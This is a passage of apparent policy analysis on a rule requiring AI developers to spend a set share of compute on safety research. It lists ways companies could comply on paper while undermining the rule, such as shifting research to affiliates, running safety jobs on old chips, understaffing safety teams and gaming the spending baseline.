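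A developer could still evade much of this by moving research outside the company, which would shrink the 8%. For instance, it could rent chips to a start-up that does capabilities research and then buy the start-up. Counting affiliates and recent acquisitions would help, but lawyers could probably find a looser arrangement that the definition didn't cover.

A developer could also run its safety jobs on old chips, or at night when customers need fewer chips. The records would show the required number of chip-hours, but the safety team would have to wait until morning for results. A rule could adjust for the type of chip more easily than for the delay.

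A developer could evade the rule while funding only real safety research. Managers could choose large, predictable experiments that use up the required compute and are unlikely to find anything that would delay a release. They could assign their best engineers to products and give the safety team plenty of chips but few people who know how to use them. Or they could wait for a safety project to finish and then use its results to train a more capable model, which the auditors could not have known would happen when they approved the project as safety research.

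The fixed baseline wouldn't constrain a developer that had spent little on safety before lawmakers proposed the rule. A developer that had spent a lot could increase its safety spending for a few years and then cut it back to the old level. Raising the baseline whenever spending rises would prevent that, but it would give every developer a reason not to raise its spending.

A developer could obey the spending rules completely and still release a model a month too early. Only testing and release standards address that decision, and they won't cover dangers the regulator hasn't thought to include.
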